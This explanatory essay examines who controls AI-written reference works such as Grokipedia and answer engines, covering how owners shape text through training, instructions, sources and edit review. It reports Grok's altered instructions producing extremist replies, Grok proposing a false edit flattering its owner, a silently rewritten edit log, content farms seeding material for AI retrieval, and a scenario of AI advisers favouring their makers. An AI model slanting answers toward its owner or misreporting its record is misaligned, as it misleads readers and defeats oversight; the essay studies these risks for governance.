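# Who controls AI-written reference works: the concentration of power over public knowledge and the options for governing it

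## What is an AI-generated reference work?

A reference work is a text that people consult for settled facts, such as an encyclopedia, dictionary or atlas. The paragraph at the top of many search results serves the same purpose. The term does not cover news or opinion. In an AI-generated reference work, the text is written by a language model, a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text like it. People wrote most of the sources behind the work, but often nobody reads the model's text before it is published.

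There are two kinds of AI-generated reference work. An AI-written encyclopedia is a standing, published collection of articles that a language model drafts and revises. The largest is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. An answer engine is a service that replies to questions with newly generated text, such as Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT search. A few companies own the models behind both. A platform owner is one of these companies, or the person who controls it, and has the final say over the model's training, instructions, sources and published output. The dispute over AI-written reference works is about how much power this control gives platform owners, and whether anyone should limit it.

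### Why readers seldom check

A reference work saves its readers labour. Someone who wants to know what a drug does could find the clinical trials and judge them, but looking the drug up leaves that work to somebody else. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok*, an essay from a blog about Wikipedia, describes most readers as people who want to check one thing and get on with their day. Checking the answer a second time makes little sense for them, because it takes more effort than the question is worth, and a reader who knew enough to spot the error usually wouldn't have needed to look it up.

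Direct evidence about the habit of checking sources is weaker than the reasoning about it. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation that published *Wikipedia at 25*, found that Google users follow links less often when the results page carries an AI summary. People click links for many reasons besides checking a source, but fewer clicks do mean that fewer people see the source.

An AI-generated article can confuse two people who share a name. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) that a Grokipedia article credits him with 19 years in minor league baseball and a short stint managing the Chicago White Sox. Grokipedia had merged him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The journalist saw the mistake at once, but a stranger would have had only the page's label, "fact-checked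 by Grok", to go by.

### How a language model produces an article

Developers train a language model long before anyone asks it for an article. They start with a huge set of adjustable numbers and a huge body of text, including web pages, books and Wikipedia. For passage after passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability. After trillions of rounds, the numbers hold a good deal of grammar and fact, though not in a form that anyone can open and edit line by line. The procedure doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones that people often write. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings they choose, which shapes its manner and the kinds of answer it tends to give.

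The operator next gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language, such as to write an encyclopedia article, follow a given structure, and trust some sources and doubt others. Readers normally never see these instructions. The public knows about Grokipedia's largely from Musk, who said that programmers told Grok, xAI's language model, to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, change and delete material. According to Musk's description, reported in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025), Grok sorts the contents of each page into what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then drops the false statements, fixes those that are only partly true and fills in whatever Wikipedia left out.

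A model learns no new facts after training ends, and its knowledge of obscure subjects is hazy. So the software around the model searches for documents and gives them to the model along with its instructions. This step, called retrieval, determines much of what an article can contain. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, observes that Grokipedia relies on whatever is on the open web, including content farms and personal blogs, and doubts that it reaches books and papers that are not online. McGrady, who edits Wikipedia, also asked Grok how it ranks sources. Grok replied that for many topics it ranks government documents and posts by verified users of X, Musk's social network, as high as peer-reviewed papers or higher. A model's account of its own workings may be wrong, so McGrady took the reply mainly as a sign of how the developers want Grokipedia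 to look. Retrieval is also the most likely source of the baseball career attributed to Adair, since a search for a name returns pages about everyone with that name.

The model then drafts the article one fragment at a time, generating each one from the instructions, the fetched documents and the text so far. The result is fluent whether or not any document supports it. Where none does, the model may fill the gap with something plausible, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's other article, about the journalist's real career, and attributed only seven to hallucination, so a check for hallucinations alone would have missed most of them. The operator can have a model check the draft before publishing it, and Grokipedia uses Grok for this step too.

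In the last step, publication, the operator's software stores the text at a web address where anyone can read it. McGrady thinks this step is decisive, because an owner who dislikes the output can filter or reorder it before it appears, whatever the training data contained. The essay offers no direct evidence of such a filter at Grokipedia, but it correctly describes what an owner can do.

### A page that stays and an answer that does not

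An encyclopedia article, once published, has an address and keeps the same words until someone or something changes them. Thousands of readers see the same text. A student can cite it, a critic can quote it, and other software can fetch it, including the software that feeds an answer engine. Researchers can copy the lot. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, gathered 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, within three days of the launch and compared them with their Wikipedia counterparts. (Both work at Cornell Tech, and Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia.)

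An answer engine retrieves sources and drafts an answer to one question in seconds, usually without leaving a public page. The wording depends on how the person phrased the question, what the search returned, anything said earlier in the conversation and some randomness that developers build into the drafting, so two people who ask the same thing may get different answers. If an answer is wrong, outsiders have no fixed place to correct it, and the next person may or may not get the same mistake. Anyone studying the answers the public gets has to ask the engine thousands of questions and save the replies.

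Answer engines also have some advantages over encyclopedias. An engine that runs a new search for each question can pick up a correction on the day a source makes it, while an encyclopedia page can stay wrong for months. The engine also usually shows links beside its text.

### Wikipedia's rules and size

Grokipedia took its starting material from Wikipedia, which is also its declared opponent. Wikipedia opened in January 2001, and by December 2025, according to Pew Research Center, it had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English. Adair puts the total at 68 million by November 2026. Over the past decade, people have opened its pages about 508 million times a day on average. More than 600,000 account holders make at least one edit in a given month. Community-approved bots make nearly 40% of all edits, mostly routine tasks such as fixing links and undoing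 vandalism.

A few bots also write Wikipedia articles. One of them, Lsjbot, has helped make the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, the second largest by number of articles. Lsjbot inserts database entries into preset sentences. This is very different from composing prose with a language model, which the English edition now bars.

Three content rules largely determine what a Wikipedia article can say. Articles must keep a neutral point of view, which means summarizing fairly and proportionately what the best available sources say about a subject. Statements must be verifiable, so that a reader can check them against a published source. Contributors may not add their own research or analysis. McGrady explains that, as a result, editors argue less about what is true and more about which sources to use and how to use them. They prefer sources that have a reputation for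 fact-checking, issue corrections and are independent of the subject.

That makes Wikipedia rely heavily on universities and the established press, so anyone who thinks those institutions lean left will see the same bias in Wikipedia. The complaint has some support. Paoli cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians in more positive language than right-leaning ones. The institute itself called its evidence of bias suggestive.

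Wikipedia is also unusually open about how its articles are made. Each article has an edit history that keeps earlier versions and records when each change was made and by which account or address. Each also has a talk page, where editors argue about the text in public. No one is in charge of approving the encyclopedia's contents. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts the site and relies on donations rather than advertising. In practice, this openness has limits. According to The Wikipedian, newcomers face a maze of policies, and the editors with the most free time often get their way.

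The last rule is Wikipedia's Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which allows anyone to copy, alter and even sell the text, provided they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. People unhappy with Wikipedia had used this licence before Musk did. Ruwiki, a 2023 copy of the Russian edition, aims to comply with Russian government policy, and Qiuwen Baike, from the same year, aims to comply with Chinese government policy.

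### Grokipedia

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly suggested Grokipedia in September 2025, at a conference of the *All-In* podcast. Musk was explaining how Grok drew on Wikipedia and other sources to build its knowledge of the world. Sacks called Wikipedia hopelessly biased and suggested publishing Grok's version under the new name. Musk announced the project soon afterwards. Its stated goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Musk had already called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he delayed Grokipedia's launch to "purge out the propaganda" from its first version.

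xAI put version 0.1 of Grokipedia online on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, roughly 12% of the number in English Wikipedia. It had started with subjects that people often look up. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the matching Wikipedia articles had drawn 4.9 billion human page views that month, about 69% of English Wikipedia's total.

About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia under the Creative Commons licence. Those articles also had a public log of what Grok had changed from the Wikipedia original. The remaining articles, which Grok had generally rewritten more, had no such log, so readers could less easily trace the changes.

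Version 0.2, released on 21 November 2025, let anyone with an account propose corrections through a short form. Readers cannot edit articles themselves. Grok decides which proposals to accept and makes those changes. The Wikipedian found that verdicts came within minutes, far faster than a reply on a Wikipedia talk page, but noted that "you're still petitioning an algorithm". The site shows the requests and their outcomes.

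By early 2026 the collection had passed 5.6 million articles, a size that English Wikipedia took more than fourteen years to reach. Updates then stopped for several months and resumed in September 2026.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought Grokipedia's owner, xAI, in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The business became SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's website now uses that name. Much of the research on Grokipedia predates these changes and refers to xAI.

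None of this changed who has the final say. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but Musk still holds about 82% of the votes. Grokipedia also doesn't have to rely on donations from its readers. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, before SpaceX bought it, and SpaceX and its investors now bear the cost.

Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a typical answer engine differ on each of the points that bear on control:

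| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteers, with some help from bots | Grok, in many articles by adapting Wikipedia's text | A language model, afresh for each question |
| Who decides | Volunteer editors, through public discussion under shared rules | Grok on individual edits; Musk's company on everything else | The company that runs the service |
| What record is public | Past versions, who made each change, and the arguments on talk pages | The current article, plus readers' edit requests and their outcomes | Usually links to sources; no public history of answers |
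| Who pays | Donors, through the Wikimedia Foundation | SpaceX | The company, mostly out of advertising and subscriptions |

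## Why would control of a reference work be a form of power?

An encyclopedia's owner can rewrite an article, but whether this gives the owner power over anyone depends on whether people believe the text and act on it, and on whether anybody else can stop or undo the change.

### What power means here

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power is concentrated when a few actors hold most of it and everyone else holds little. It can rest on money, weapons, public office, or control over facts and knowledge. Scholars call the last of these epistemic power. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for cases where AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse, and no reference work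 gives anyone close to that much power today.

Some owners may never use their control over a reference work, but having it can still be a form of domination. In *Epistemic Domination*, the philosopher Harris (2023) defines epistemic domination as one party's capacity to control the evidence available to another, when the other has no such capacity in return. Evidence includes what people tell us, so parents dominate small children in this sense, whether or not they use their control and however kindly they mean it. Two partners who rely equally on each other for information each have a reason to deal fairly with the other, but an encyclopedia's readers have no similar control over its owner.

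*Digital Domination* (2025) uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". A judge regularly interferes in people's choices but is accountable, because the judge has to give reasons and a higher court can overrule the judgment.

Owners can use epistemic power deliberately, for example by instructing a model to go easy on their own companies. Text can also mislead the public without anyone intending it. When Grokipedia merged two men called Bill Adair, the mistake didn't serve any purpose of Musk's, so it wasn't an exercise of power by Weber's definition. Many cases will be harder to classify. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warns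 that AI advisers may come to favour the companies that built them. The companies might train them to do so, or might not think about how training could skew them. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that AI development contains hidden sources of influence, which society then amplifies.

An order to publish a model's instructions would expose only a slant that somebody had written into them. Outsiders would have to measure the model's output to find any other slant.

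### The argument in four premises

The case against private control of AI-written reference works comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliance: people, and the software that answers their questions, take settled facts from a small number of sources.
2. Alterability: the owner of an AI-written source can change its text cheaply and without outsiders seeing.
3. Influence: changed text changes what people believe or decide.
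4. Weak contestability: readers and rivals cannot easily detect a change, dispute it or go elsewhere.

Therefore the owner holds power over public knowledge without accountability to match.

Nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. (They work at Google, which owns one of the largest answer engines.) That part of the reliance premise is beyond dispute, but how few sources people depend on is disputed. *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels* (Miller, 2022) describes a person as being in an epistemic funnel when most of their information on a topic comes from one media company, which can then change the person's beliefs by severely skewing what it supplies. A funnel can cover a single topic, so an encyclopedia that has little influence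 on what people think about inflation could still supply nearly everything a stranger ever reads about a small-town councillor.

Answer engines may narrow the sources further. A search engine gave users a ranked list of competing pages, whereas an answer engine combines the pages into one reply, a change that *AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls "epistemic centralization". The difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because people using a search engine often looked only at the first few results, though they could at least see that others existed.

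Software relies on reference works too. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and made up 3% of the weighted training mix. A false statement in an encyclopedia can therefore reach people who never read the encyclopedia. The reliance premise would be wrong if people usually compared several independent sources for the same fact, or if hardly any people or systems used the AI-written work.

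The alterability premise is about engineering and cost. The publisher of a printed encyclopedia could slant the next edition, but the old volumes stayed on the shelves, and any librarian could compare the two. The owner of an AI-written encyclopedia can apply one new instruction to millions of articles and replace the old text everywhere at once. Evidence that models often fail to follow such instructions would count against the premise. So would a complete public log of every edit, with its date and the decision behind it, if the owner could not disable or alter the log.

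*DeliberationBench* (2026) cites, as grounds for concern, experiments in which language models substantially shifted people's political opinions. These experiments give some support to the premise that a reference work influences what its readers believe and decide. But reading an encyclopedia entry differs from talking to a persuasive chatbot, so the finding may not carry over. A direct test would give some readers the original article and others an altered one, then compare their beliefs and decisions. If the two groups did not differ across many topics, the premise would be doubtful.

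Even then, a test on the general public could miss the readers who matter most. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar suggested that narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, may be a more important check on power than the wider public. A slanted article may therefore do more harm by misleading one reporter than by misleading a thousand casual readers.

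Contestability is the ability of outsiders to see how a statement came about, challenge it and get a reasoned decision. Whether it is weak is only partly a factual question. Researchers can measure how often outsiders notice a slanted change, how often a complaint gets it reversed, and how many readers leave. If all three were common, the premise that contestability is weak would be false. But how much contestability is enough is a value judgement, and the phrase "accountability to match" in the conclusion also expresses one.

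Mehdizadeh and colleagues think a language model makes accountability harder because an assertion normally has a speaker who can answer for it. Wikipedia's public revision histories preserve some human responsibility even when the editors are anonymous. However, Grokipedia belongs to a company with a known address and a famous owner, while a pseudonymous Wikipedia editor who inserts a lie may be impossible to find. But knowing who is responsible for a work is less useful than knowing who changed a particular sentence and why.

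The argument also has a gap, because all four premises have to be true of the same work. A great many people rely on Wikipedia, but no owner can quietly rewrite it. Musk's company can rewrite Grokipedia, but that gives it little power if few people or systems use the site. Answer engines probably come closest to meeting all four conditions, because they have a large audience and their text leaves no public history. Grokipedia could reach some of that audience if answer engines drew on its articles.

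### Who makes the argument

McGrady's version of the argument applies most directly to Grokipedia. People who compile encyclopedias have needed the consent of the powerful since the first century, when Pliny the Elder, who had ties to the emperors Vespasian and Titus, wrote his *Natural History*. Wikipedia broke with this pattern because it has no owner and needs nobody's permission to publish. McGrady sees Grokipedia as a return to the older arrangement, with new technology and Musk in place of the emperor. The objection is to who has final say over the content, and it would hold even if Grokipedia changed no reader's mind. McGrady doubts that Grokipedia has much of an audience, so the essay supports the premises about alterability and contestability far more than the one about reliance.

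*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) applies a similar comparison to the whole industry, describing a handful of AI firms as "de-facto arbiters" of truth and comparing them with the Catholic Church at the time of Galileo's trial. The two do share some features, such as centralized gatekeeping and the exclusion of marginal voices. But the comparison fits reference works less well, because much of it concerns social media companies removing posts, and because the Inquisition could punish people for disagreeing, whereas someone who disbelieves Grokipedia faces no punishment.

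Legal scholars tend to be more cautious about how much power any company has. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, defines epistemic authority as the capacity to shape or influence what others believe, and argues that a platform's share of it depends on who else can influence the same people. Facebook had a great deal in Myanmar, where people had few other sources of information and the state was limited in what it could do. Platforms in China have little because the government has so much. In Brazil, Musk refused the supreme court's orders to remove certain accounts from X, the court had the site blocked nationwide, and he eventually gave in and paid the fine. This suggests that an AI-written encyclopedia needs the most scrutiny in languages and subjects with few alternatives, rather than in English-language politics, which gets most of the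 attention but has plenty of other sources.

Forethought's researchers are concerned with a much larger danger, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar describes three routes to it: seizing institutions with the help of AI, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and "epistemic interference", which erodes most people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interests. The process could be gradual, with elections continuing but deciding less and less. In one scenario Hadshar invents, a dominant AI company wants to merge with a rival, and people ask their AI advisers about the deal. The advisers run mostly on the two companies' models and argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

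Hadshar's profile calls epistemic interference the least well studied of the three routes and says it probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself. Hadshar also told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving at the level it had then reached, she would worry about moderate concentration, not the extreme kind. Reference works are a small part of this problem, but they matter because people who are wrong about who holds power are less likely to resist it. That is a good reason to watch knowledge sources early, but it is little evidence of how much power Grokipedia has now.

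The same group has proposed tools that would make a slant easier to catch. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five:

- Context notes would appear beside misleading text anywhere on the web, if readers with differing views were likely to find them helpful.
- A rhetoric checker would highlight passages that mislead or misrepresent their sources.
- Reliability scores would show how often a public figure's or organisation's past statements held up.
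- Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and follow it back through each citation to the original evidence.
- Published tests would measure, among other things, whether a model favours its maker. A "flip test" swaps the company named in an otherwise identical question and checks whether the model's answer changes.

All of these tools would help with weak contestability, because they would make it easier for outsiders to notice what an owner had done. Forethought estimated that, at late-2025 prices, checking a tweet-length text and writing a note would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial for a text with thousands of readers. Checking every sentence one person reads in an hour would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. Getting people to use the tools and trust the good ones would be harder than paying for them, because unreliable sources would have a strong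 incentive to attack the ratings and launch rival tools. Whoever ran a popular tool would also gain some of the power it was meant to check. Forethought argues that outsiders should therefore be able to audit the tool's method, as critics also demand of encyclopedias.

### A rival diagnosis: the model, whoever owns it

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that the main problem is how developers build language models. Some languages and cultures supply far more of the training text than others, and their assumptions become the model's default, which nobody can trace to a source or remove. They say later adjustments change only the model's output, not the knowledge encoded in it. As a result, one way of knowing becomes the norm and every other way becomes a deviation from it. Abiri and Towfigh call this the majority's way of knowing, though they also describe the training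 text as overwhelmingly English-language and Western. This majority is of text published online, and most of the world's population is outside it.

The essay gives the example of a religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum. The school can choose its own books, but the AI also brings a way of reasoning that is secular and Western by default, even if the AI's owner has no agenda. The school can't easily build a replacement, because training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and most minority languages don't have enough text to train one. In a 2025 benchmark that the essay cites, the best models scored 80.7% in English and 57.0% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language.

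Abiri and Towfigh therefore propose a different remedy, in which law regulates the training process, including the choice of data, the methods for aligning a model with human values, and the model's basic design. They point to early research that might make this practical. In one design, a general model draws on a pool of smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community. Other researchers have had people from under-represented language communities review training data, or have trained models to reflect the full range of human values instead of the majority's preference. Abiri and Towfigh concede that none of these is a finished solution.

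Remedies aimed at owners would not solve this problem. A cooperative with elected editors and a perfect edit log would still publish the model's defaults if it used the same model as everyone else. Nor would balanced training data stop an owner from instructing the model to treat newspapers as unreliable. Abiri and Towfigh treat such late adjustments as superficial, and they may be right about the model's inner workings, but readers of an encyclopedia see only the model's output, so a superficial adjustment is enough for an owner who wants to change an article.

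The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If companies with similar training data produce encyclopedias that disagree sharply about politics, something other than the data must explain the difference, and the owners' choices are an obvious candidate. If the encyclopedias share the same weaknesses, such as thin or patronising articles on Yoruba religion, training is the more likely cause. Both diagnoses could easily be right, but on different subjects.

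### Objections and replies

Somebody has always decided what goes into an encyclopedia. *Britannica* had editors, Wikipedia has volunteers whom critics accuse of bias, and Harris thinks some epistemic domination is unavoidable, because specialists will always control much of the evidence in their fields. That is true of every reference work, so the better complaint is about how many people share the decisions and whether they have to explain them. In Harris's account, one party's domination usually shrinks as another party gains control over the same evidence. Wikipedia's editors limit one another in this way every day, in public, but Grokipedia has no comparable group sharing its decisions. A single owner with the final say is nothing new, and McGrady would agree, but the owner can now revise more quickly and completely than in print.

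Readers can also stop using a reference work. McGrady asks how many people want a commercial encyclopedia that promotes its owner's products and follows a billionaire's views, and imagines one started by McDonald's. Harris argues in *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that blatant control tends to fail because people notice it, become suspicious and look for other information. This is why some authoritarian governments make unwelcome material inconvenient to find instead of banning it.

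This objection is persuasive about crude bias but much less so about a small slant in articles that few readers could check. Hadshar similarly told Qureshi that people might stop using AI systems that were bad enough, but she fears that the systems won't be so obviously bad. Losing readers also doesn't have to hurt the owner. It would ruin a newspaper that lived on subscriptions, but SpaceX can keep paying for Grokipedia however few people visit. The risk of losing readers still limits the owner's power, since an owner who wants to keep a broad audience can't move the text very far from what that audience already knows.

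A third reply is that owners have a right to publish their views. Rich people have long bought newspapers for influence, and *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* compares buying a platform to this, though perhaps on a larger scale. That right is a good argument against banning Grokipedia, and speech law would also restrict what a government could do, but it doesn't show that the owner lacks power. Newspaper proprietors had both the right and the power, and journalism responded with unions, reporting standards, press councils and rules on editorial independence. The *Texas Law Review* essay takes these as signs that power over information can be restrained to some degree, but notes that authoritarian states have often captured the press anyway. Many of these checks depended on employees. A proprietor needed reporters and editors, who could refuse an order, resign or tell a rival paper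 about it. A company whose model writes the articles needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

The most hopeful objection is that AI will produce more encyclopedias, and so more points of view. Training a large model is expensive, but running an encyclopedia on somebody else's model is not, so a church, a trade union or a university could publish its own. Marchal and colleagues doubt that this would bring real variety. If most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the systems may converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. But if this reply is right, and AI-written works come out much the same whoever runs them, then owners matter less than the four premises imply, and Abiri and Towfigh are closer to the truth.

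If the works do differ, readers have to decide which to believe. Harris warns that people who receive conflicting evidence from several powerful sources can become disoriented and unsure whom to trust, and may end up choosing beliefs out of party loyalty. Having ten encyclopedias also doesn't protect someone who reads only one, as Miller's idea of a funnel implies. More encyclopedias would help most if readers were shown where they disagreed. Few people would compare them by hand for a passing question, but software could do so routinely.

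## How can an owner change what an AI-written encyclopedia says?

The owner of an AI-written encyclopedia can change its text by changing the model's training, its standing instructions, the sources it may retrieve or the rules for accepting edits. The owner can also have the model rewrite the whole encyclopedia or stop updating it. These methods differ greatly in speed and precision, and outsiders are more likely to notice some than others.

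### Training

Training is the slowest method. An owner can change the text a model learns from or the later training on chosen examples and ratings (called fine-tuning), but either change reaches readers only with a new version of the model. Neither is precise, because changing how a model writes about one politician may also alter what it writes about others. Developers also have few substitutes for the sources they dislike. Musk wants to replace Wikipedia, but according to the British magazine Prospect, his company's model, Grok, depends heavily on it for training data, as virtually all large language models do.

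Outsiders can't see the training data or the ratings unless the company publishes them. They can put the same questions to an old and a new version of the model, but any difference in the answers might come from new instructions rather than new training. Where a company sells direct access to its models, researchers can rule this out by giving both versions identical instructions. They can't do this with a finished encyclopedia article, which combines the effects of everything the owner did.

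### Instructions, and the changes to Grok in 2025

Changing an instruction takes much less work. An employee adds a sentence, and it affects the next text the model writes. Several incidents in 2025 involving Grok, which also answers users' questions on X, showed how quickly this can work.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible.

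In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update, which had been live for 16 hours, included instructions to Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts.

Neither statement attributed a change to Musk. The *New York Times* published better evidence of his involvement in an analysis that September. On 10 July, Grok had given misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" reply and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version of Grok gave low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's, as the answer. The newspaper also tested different versions of Grok's instructions on 41 political questions. By 11 July, the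 answers to more than half had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, so the instructions gave fairly imprecise control over Grok's answers.

These incidents show that Musk's company can redirect Grok within a day, and that Musk has personally intervened over an answer he disliked. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, summarises the *Times* analysis as finding that Musk manipulated Grok's responses case by case. But these incidents involved a chatbot and happened before Grokipedia opened. The encyclopedia runs on the same family of models but may not have the same instructions. Musk said on launch day that Grokipedia was "fully open source", but two days later the company had released no public code for the system behind it, according to Wikipedia's article on the site.

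People noticed Grok's lapses quickly because the chatbot replies in public, and thousands saw the same strange remarks on the same day. An instruction to soften criticism of one industry across a few hundred encyclopedia articles would be much harder to spot. Someone would need copies of those articles from before and after the change, and a reason to compare them.

### Sources

An owner can be more selective by controlling which sources the software retrieves. If it never retrieves a certain newspaper, a story that only that newspaper reported is unlikely to reach an article. Wikipedia's editors also rate sources, but anyone can read their list and the arguments behind it, while Grokipedia's readers have to infer from the footnotes which sources are favored.

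*Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, by Renée DiResta, reports that about 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations, or 6%, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classed as deprecated or generally unreliable. (DiResta studies online manipulation at Georgetown University and is the subject of a Grokipedia biography.) This count doesn't show whether Grokipedia has a rule favouring such sources or just has no rule against them. An outsider could learn more by proposing the same correction several times, each with a different source, and recording which versions Grok accepts.

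Retrieval also gives some influence to people who don't own the encyclopedia. In the podcast interview *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta describes Russian and Iranian content farms that publish material for AI systems to pick up. She also recalls a screenshot from the Los Angeles mayoral primary that seemed to show candidate Spencer Pratt gaining nothing from a newly counted batch of votes. For a while Grok's replies to users on X confirmed this, because the screenshot was genuine. But Pratt's total was updated an instant later, and Grok's replies changed once the Associated Press and others explained this. So a slanted sentence in an AI-written article may come from someone the owner doesn't know.

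### Which edits Grok accepts

To propose a change to Grokipedia, a reader highlights some text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarises the change in a form, optionally adding new wording and sources. The proposal is queued as "in review" until Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected". An approved edit is marked "implemented" once it is in the article. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the journalist Charlie Savage (2026) reports that an experienced Wikipedia editor, who had submitted more than 100 suggestions under a pseudonym, described the job to him as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind.

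The owner sets the criteria Grok uses to judge proposed edits. Outsiders can study its decisions if the site publishes them. In December 2025, the site displayed a running total of 22,319 approved edits but offered no way to see what they were, which pages they affected or who had proposed them (Hart, 2025, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, The Verge). By January the site had a live feed of edits, and each article later had its own public log.

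The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used that feed to collect edits made between October 2025 and January 2026, and CJR published the results in February. At first most suggestions came from people. Suggestions from Grok jumped in December and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from humans. The median time to a decision was about three minutes.

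Grok rejects a third of the edits it proposes, so it is doing some kind of checking. But the same model proposes and reviews those edits, with the same blind spots in both roles. Its acceptance rates for its own edits and for people's are similar, but this doesn't show that it applied the same standard to both, because the proposed edits were different.

Some of Grok's decisions look sensible. It suggested adding to the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters because of his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". It then rejected its own suggestion on the grounds that it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". Many Wikipedia editors would have said the same. To find out whether Grok applies this rule evenly, someone would have to compare how it treats similar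 disputes involving Republicans.

Another suggestion was false and favoured the owner. On 31 January 2026, a day after a new batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk. The new batch mentioned him several times, though a mention is not evidence of wrongdoing. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the edit.

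The proposal could have come about without Musk using the encyclopedia to clean up his reputation. Grok's suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, where Musk has many defenders, so Grok may have picked up a false post. It may also have relied on information from before the new release. Still, the incident shows that the system could generate a flattering falsehood about its owner that needed only one more automated decision to be published.

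### Rewriting everything at once

Grokipedia began as a mass rewrite of Wikipedia's pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with more references, edits and reverts, which are edits that undo somebody else's. Grok therefore rewrote pages more often where Wikipedia's editors disagreed. That pattern is consistent with an owner who wants a different account of disputed subjects, but also with a model told to update articles, since people edit a page more when its subject keeps changing.

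A second mass rewrite seems to have taken place on 14 March 2026. The company didn't announce it, and it came to light months later only because it had a side effect on the edit log. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that many edits listed as accepted in the Tow Center's archive appeared as rejected in the current logs for the same pages.

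The article on the actress Prunella Scales shows how this happened. The Tow Center's archive contains ten edits to it from Grokipedia's launch week, all marked as approved. The software attaches each proposed edit to a highlighted passage. When Grok approved an edit, it changed the article, and the log recorded the approval. The March rewrite then altered the article's wording. When the software could no longer find the highlighted passage, it changed the log entry to "rejected" with the message "Highlighted section not found".

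By August, the status of nine of the ten Scales edits in the log had changed from accepted to rejected, although the article still appears to contain what they proposed. Anyone who first opened the log then would have wrongly concluded that Grok had turned down those nine corrections.

Only the Tow Center's copy revealed the mistake, and by then nobody could have made another copy in the same way. A page saved by the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, shows that the live feed was still working on 12 January, but by 5 March its address returned an error.

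The relabelling looks like a bug, because it didn't favour any side and the error message describes a technical failure. But it shows that the log isn't tamper-proof. The company's software rewrote past decisions in bulk, and somebody who wanted to hide one could presumably do the same on purpose.

### The halt in April

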